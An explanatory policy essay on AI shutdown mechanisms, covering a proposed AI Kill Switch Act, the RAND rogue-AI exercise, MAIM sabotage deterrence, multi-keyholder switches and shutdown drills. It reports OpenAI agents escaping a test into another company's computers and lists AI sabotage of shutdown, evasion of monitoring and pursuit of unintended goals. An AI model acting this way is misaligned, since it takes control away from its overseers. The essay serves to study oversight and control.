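An official with a remote switch can act on a weak suspicion. If only one alarm in 1,000 is genuine, halting for a day at every alarm costs $10 billion for each genuine one, far less than the harm it would probably prevent. Given these figures, an official who has only missiles should not fire them even if the harm is certain. If the harm were $1 trillion, firing them would be justified once the probability of harm reached 12 percent.

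Unlike a missile strike, which nobody can undo, a reversible halt also gives investigators time. After a day, they may know enough to decide whether to restart the computers or keep them off.

The person who decides may not bear all the costs. A company that would go bankrupt after paying $10 billion in damages can lose only $10 billion, even if the harm is $100 billion. If a month's halt costs the company $1 billion, halting is worthwhile for the company only when the probability of disaster exceeds 11 percent, ten times society's threshold. Between those two thresholds, carrying on benefits the company at everyone else's expense, so somebody outside the company needs the power to order a halt. Officials have their own bias against ordering one, however, because they will be blamed for halting a harmless system and can seldom prove that they prevented a disaster.

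### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would give the Secretary of Homeland Security the power to order a shutdown. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, proposed the bill days after OpenAI announced that its agent had gone rogue, according to *AI 'kill switch' bill floated by US House lawmakers* (Rozen, 2026). The House lists it as H.R. 9917, introduced on July 23, 2026.

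The bill would apply to any company that sells access to an AI system that took more than $100 million worth of computing to develop, if the company earned at least $500 million from such technology in the previous year. The company would have to maintain the technical ability to stop the system producing output, cut off its users and shut it down.

The Secretary could order any of these steps after a "covered incident". Examples are unintended behaviour that kills ten people or does $100 million of damage, sabotage of a shutdown instruction, and an AI pursuing a goal its developer did not intend. The Secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but would not need a judge's approval. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours and go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. Asking for reconsideration would not suspend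 the order.

This sets a different threshold from the one in the model. The Secretary must find that an incident has already occurred, so a 2 percent chance of a catastrophe would not justify an order, even if halting for a day cost almost nothing. The definition of an incident softens this a little, because it includes an AI evading its monitoring, even if the AI has not yet hurt anyone.

A company that ignored an order could be fined up to $20 million a day. A company that earned $30 billion a year from its AI would take in about $82 million a day, so it could afford the fine. The Secretary could also ask the Attorney General to take the company to court, which is probably the more serious threat.

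Many systems would fall outside the bill. It would not bind a small company, or somebody who downloads a model and runs it privately. It would cover a company that rents out satellites only if the company also sold access to a large enough AI system. The bill also excludes incidents during "structured testing". OpenAI's agents were in a test when they broke out, so its lawyers might argue that the bill excludes the very breach that prompted it. The government could answer that the test was no longer structured once the agents were inside another company's computers.

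Because the bill doesn't address where the hardware is, a covered company would have to be able to shut down its AI in orbit as well as in Texas, which is more than its radio licence requires. But the bill doesn't require a second command path, a power switch the AI can't reach, or a test of either. The department would have to publish voluntary standards for shutdown, which could include these details. It would also have to verify each shutdown, by means such as audits, telemetry or on-site inspection. Inspecting a satellite on site is impractical, and the telemetry may come from the operator.

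An order would also oblige the company to preserve the weights. That helps investigators, but it means that somebody could start the AI again.

Leicht objects that a law passed after the fact is useless if nobody can reach the agents it is meant to stop. The objection is weaker if Congress acts before the satellites launch, since the companies could still build in a shutdown switch. Some of the bill's supporters think companies would benefit from doing so, and the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu published one supporter's argument that developers who can shut down their agents will win customers from those who can't.

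### Earlier and narrower rules

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest AI models to build in the ability to carry out a "full shutdown" before training began. This duty would have covered only copies under the developer's control, but the bill would also have required operators of large computing clusters to be able to shut down the machines a customer was using. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, arguing that its focus on the largest models could give the public a false sense of security about smaller ones.

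The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings them to a halt in a safe state. Whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on what people use it for, such as hiring staff or running critical infrastructure. The general-purpose models behind many AI agents come under other rules. These let the European Commission make a company restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but withdrawing a model from the European market does not stop it from running on a satellite.

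Sixteen companies also promised, at a summit in Seoul in 2024, not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they would set themselves. This promise is mostly about whether to go ahead with a model, and no regulator enforces it. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND study (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), found that companies' safety frameworks differed on how to escalate a risk and that there were no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response.

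Governments are not much further along in deciding who would order a shutdown. The Future Society, an AI policy nonprofit, notes that California, New York and the EU require companies to report AI incidents, but that no US federal plan covers what happens when a system crosses a dangerous threshold. China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025). The listing shows that officials take the danger seriously, but someone would still have to decide which machines to turn off.

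### RAND's exercise with a rogue AI

The best evidence on how officials might make that decision comes from Robot Insurgency, a game that RAND ran four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025. In each two-hour run, 11 to 14 participants played the heads of departments on the US National Security Council and had to agree on advice for the president. Current or former government officials filled 17 of the 50 places across the four runs, and analysts filled the rest.

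In the first turn, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and utilities had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was behind it. The participants' advice depended almost entirely on whom they suspected. They regarded an attack by China as an act of war and wanted to prepare for a confrontation over Taiwan, but if a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's help to lock down networks before the AI spread. They could hardly do both, but they found some measures that made sense in either case, including isolating possibly compromised data centres and protecting military communications.

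In the second turn, set a week later, the players learned that AI agents were responsible and had spread around the world. Every group tried to shut down infected machines and disconnect critical infrastructure. They hesitated because they didn't know which machines were most at risk, whether the government could switch off only those, or how much a shutdown would harm the economy and the public. Some suggested that the switches would have to be built into the hardware, since an AI might control the software. They also wanted to attack the AI but were unsure how, with ideas ranging from isolating one data centre to using an electromagnetic pulse.

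In the model's terms, the participants did not know p in the first turn or C in the second. Better information about both would have helped them more than a stronger weapon. But the exercise is weak evidence of what a real government would do. The participants had no prepared plan, by design, and no one's job or city was at risk from their advice. Two-thirds of them were also analysts, who may be more willing to recommend a shutdown than the people who would be held responsible for it.

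### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI

A government can also try to stop an AI that belongs to another country. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a form of deterrence called mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. They expect no great power to let a rival build a superintelligence, an AI far better than people at almost everything, because the rival could then dominate it. Each would threaten to sabotage the other's project, first with cyberattacks and covert operations and, as a last resort, with missiles. If the threats are believable, neither side races to build a superintelligence.

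A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) a state threatens to wreck a rival's AI project before it succeeds. The state therefore has to be able to reach the project. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that states can do this today, because the largest data centres are too big and hot to hide easily underground and security at most AI companies is lax.

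Critics doubt that a state would know when to strike. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that a rival's progress is harder to observe reliably than MAIM assumes. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that any race to superintelligence has this problem, and that MAIM at least gives states a reason to accept inspections. They also report David Abecassis's objection that AI systems might improve themselves into a superintelligence within days or weeks, too quickly for anyone to respond, but they think months or years more likely.

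A threat may also fail even when the rival believes it. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary by Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), argues that a country loses its AI program whether it gives in or is sabotaged, so it might as well keep going. Hendrycks and Khoja quote this objection and reply that threats can still slow a determined rival, because it has to spend money on protecting its data centres. The reply is fair, but it implies that MAIM may delay a superintelligence without preventing one.

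In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney gives a 70 percent chance that China would expect to be almost totally disempowered if the United States alone had superintelligence. If China did expect this, he gives a 60 percent chance that it would carry out sabotage that delayed American AI by at least six months, and if it did, a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25 percent chance of all three. These are one person's judgements, but they show that MAIM can be more likely to fail than to succeed even when each step is likely.

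Moving the hardware out of reach removes the milder threats first. Delaney's list of possible sabotage includes hiring criminals to cut a data centre's fibre-optic cables or damage its grid connection, but a satellite has neither. A rival could still attack the control room and the launch site, or try to hack the satellite, but if those attempts failed, it would soon have only missiles left. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that deterrence resting only on missiles would be dangerously unstable.

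Leicht nevertheless thinks that orbit could preserve deterrence, because satellites are so exposed to attack. He worries that one country might launch satellites faster than its rivals could build weapons to shoot them down, and therefore tentatively argues for building anti-satellite weapons in large numbers. Even a country that could not destroy a whole fleet could threaten to fill the fleet's orbits with debris, which would do the most harm to the country with the most satellites.

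That threat differs from MAIM's, in which sabotage is supposed to stop the dangerous project. Debris might leave most of the project's computers running for some time while ruining the orbit for everyone. A country with few satellites could make the threat more believably than the United States or China, since it has less to lose. Because no people would be aboard, an attack might be easier to order and less likely to start a war. The threat would not work on an AI that had already escaped its owner's control, unless the AI also cared about the use of space. Leicht himself calls the weapons "imprecise, escalatory, and sometimes suicidal".

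MAIM also gives states a reason to leave their AI projects vulnerable. Delaney notes that people who favour it might oppose the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals can observe the projects and attack them without missiles. But a vulnerability left for a foreign intelligence service is also open to criminals, and possibly to the AI. A remote stop command, by contrast, needs a channel that only its authorised users can enter.

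### Who should hold the keys?

A dependable switch is valuable to anyone who wants to silence a competitor or a critic. A president could use it on a company that refused to work for the military, and say afterwards that the company's AI had seemed dangerous. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the Secretary would have to report each order to Congress, but the AI would stay off while the company appealed. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists illegitimate power grabs among the problems that designers of such a system must solve. It also raises the possibility of a hostile AI using the switch to turn off other AI systems.

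Requiring several people to agree makes abuse harder. Suppose five keyholders decide independently, and each would approve a justified shutdown with 90 percent probability and an abusive one with 10 percent. The table shows how the number of signatures required affects the chance that each kind of shutdown is approved.

| Signatures needed | Chance that a justified shutdown goes ahead | Chance that an abusive one goes ahead |
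|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 99.999% | 41% |
| 2 of 5 | 99.95% | 8% |
| 3 of 5 | 99.1% | 0.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 92% | 0.05% |
| 5 of 5 | 59% | 0.001% |

Requiring three of five keyholders to agree does better on both counts than relying on one trusted person, who would fail to order a tenth of the justified shutdowns and approve a tenth of the abusive ones. The advantage depends on the keyholders being independent. If they are all officials whom the same president can dismiss, they may act as one. A court, a regulator, an opposition party and a foreign ally would be harder to bring under common control, but also harder to reach in the middle of the night.

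Chips with an expiring licence stop running unless the keyholders sign to renew it. If all five had to sign, any one could halt the AI by refusing. That would suit countries that distrust one another's AI, though each could also stop the others' chips.

The number of signatures required could rise with the severity of the step. One keyholder might be allowed to pause a satellite's AI for a day, while extending the pause would require three and destroying the satellite would require all five. An abusive pause would then end after a day unless two more keyholders joined in. The Act similarly calls for the department to consider graduated measures, such as slowing an AI down before shutting it off.

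### Drills and outside inspectors

People have more reason to believe in a shutdown if they have seen it work. Somani and colleagues recommend that AI companies set out who escalates a problem to whom, and hold regular exercises to check that the procedure works. An operator could, for instance, switch off a satellite's AI without warning the staff, time the shutdown, and turn the AI back on.

If a switch works in all of n independent drills, we can be 95 percent confident that it fails less than about 3/n of the time. Sixty successful drills support a failure rate below 5 percent, and 300 support one below 1 percent. At one drill a month, 300 would take 25 years. An operator could test 300 satellites in a day, but if they all depended on the same control room and signing key, that would count as only one test of the room and key.

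Drills tend to use cheap, reversible methods, since no operator can bring down a whole fleet every month for practice. They also test equipment better than they test people's willingness to act. An officer who turns off a satellite in an exercise knows it will be back within the hour, but may hesitate when a real order would cost the company a billion dollars.

Rival governments would want to check the results for themselves. Ansari argues for the standard nuclear inspectors use, which requires that tampering leave evidence, even if it remains possible. Software has identified AI training from power use and network traffic with 95 percent accuracy, but only in cloud data centres whose owners were cooperating. Nobody has systematically tested it against an owner who disguises the work. Confirming a shutdown should be easier than working out what a running data centre is doing, because power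 use should fall almost to zero. Ansari finds that the mechanisms a treaty would need most, such as meters built into chips, are the least developed.

### Building an "Off Switch" in advance

Barnett and Scher, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), want governments to prepare to halt all dangerous AI development and use worldwide, not just one rogue system, for decades if necessary. They use the term "Off Switch" for the equipment, laws and institutions that would allow a legitimate authority to do this. They believe the world will eventually need such a halt, because they expect superintelligence to lead to human extinction by default.

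Their argument for building it does not depend on that forecast. Someone who gives extinction a 1 percent chance might still want the option to stop, and the same equipment would help against terrorists who misuse AI. The cost model partly supports their argument. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance each year of an AI disaster costing $1 trillion, and preparation raises the chance of stopping it in time from 20 to 80 percent. Preparation is then worth $6 billion a year, so a system that cost $10 billion to build would pay for itself in under two years. These figures are made up, but under many others the benefit would still depend on how much preparation improves the odds, and it would disappear if leaders would never use the switch.

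Barnett and Scher also answer the worry about tyranny. They think a treaty with the same rules for every member would concentrate less power than a race in which one country gained control of superintelligence and imposed a halt on the rest. That comparison is convincing if a race is the only alternative, but less so to people who expect control of AI to remain dispersed, because in their view the Off Switch would create a central power that did not exist before. Barnett and Scher rate their own plan's risk of locking in a bad political order as medium, the same as for a world of mutual sabotage.

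Barnett and Scher's precedents are encouraging but imperfect. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, but substitutes for those chemicals existed. The Biological Weapons Convention bans a whole class of weapons, but it has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme after joining it. Barnett and Scher acknowledge that AI is harder to give up, because it is so useful to economies and armies, and harder to monitor, because the same chips are also used for harmless work.

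No detailed design for a halt exists yet. Barnett and Scher list the questions its designers would have to answer, including who would be in charge, how many false alarms to accept, and how widely AI could spread before a halt became impossible. They ask what the simplest useful version would be and give the example of a switch that works only inside the United States, although the halt they want would have to be global. They also ask whether the president could halt AI development tomorrow, under what legal powers, and which parts need to be built long before anyone uses them. For an orbital data centre, these parts include the payload's power switch and any licence check in the chips, which engineers have to install before launch.
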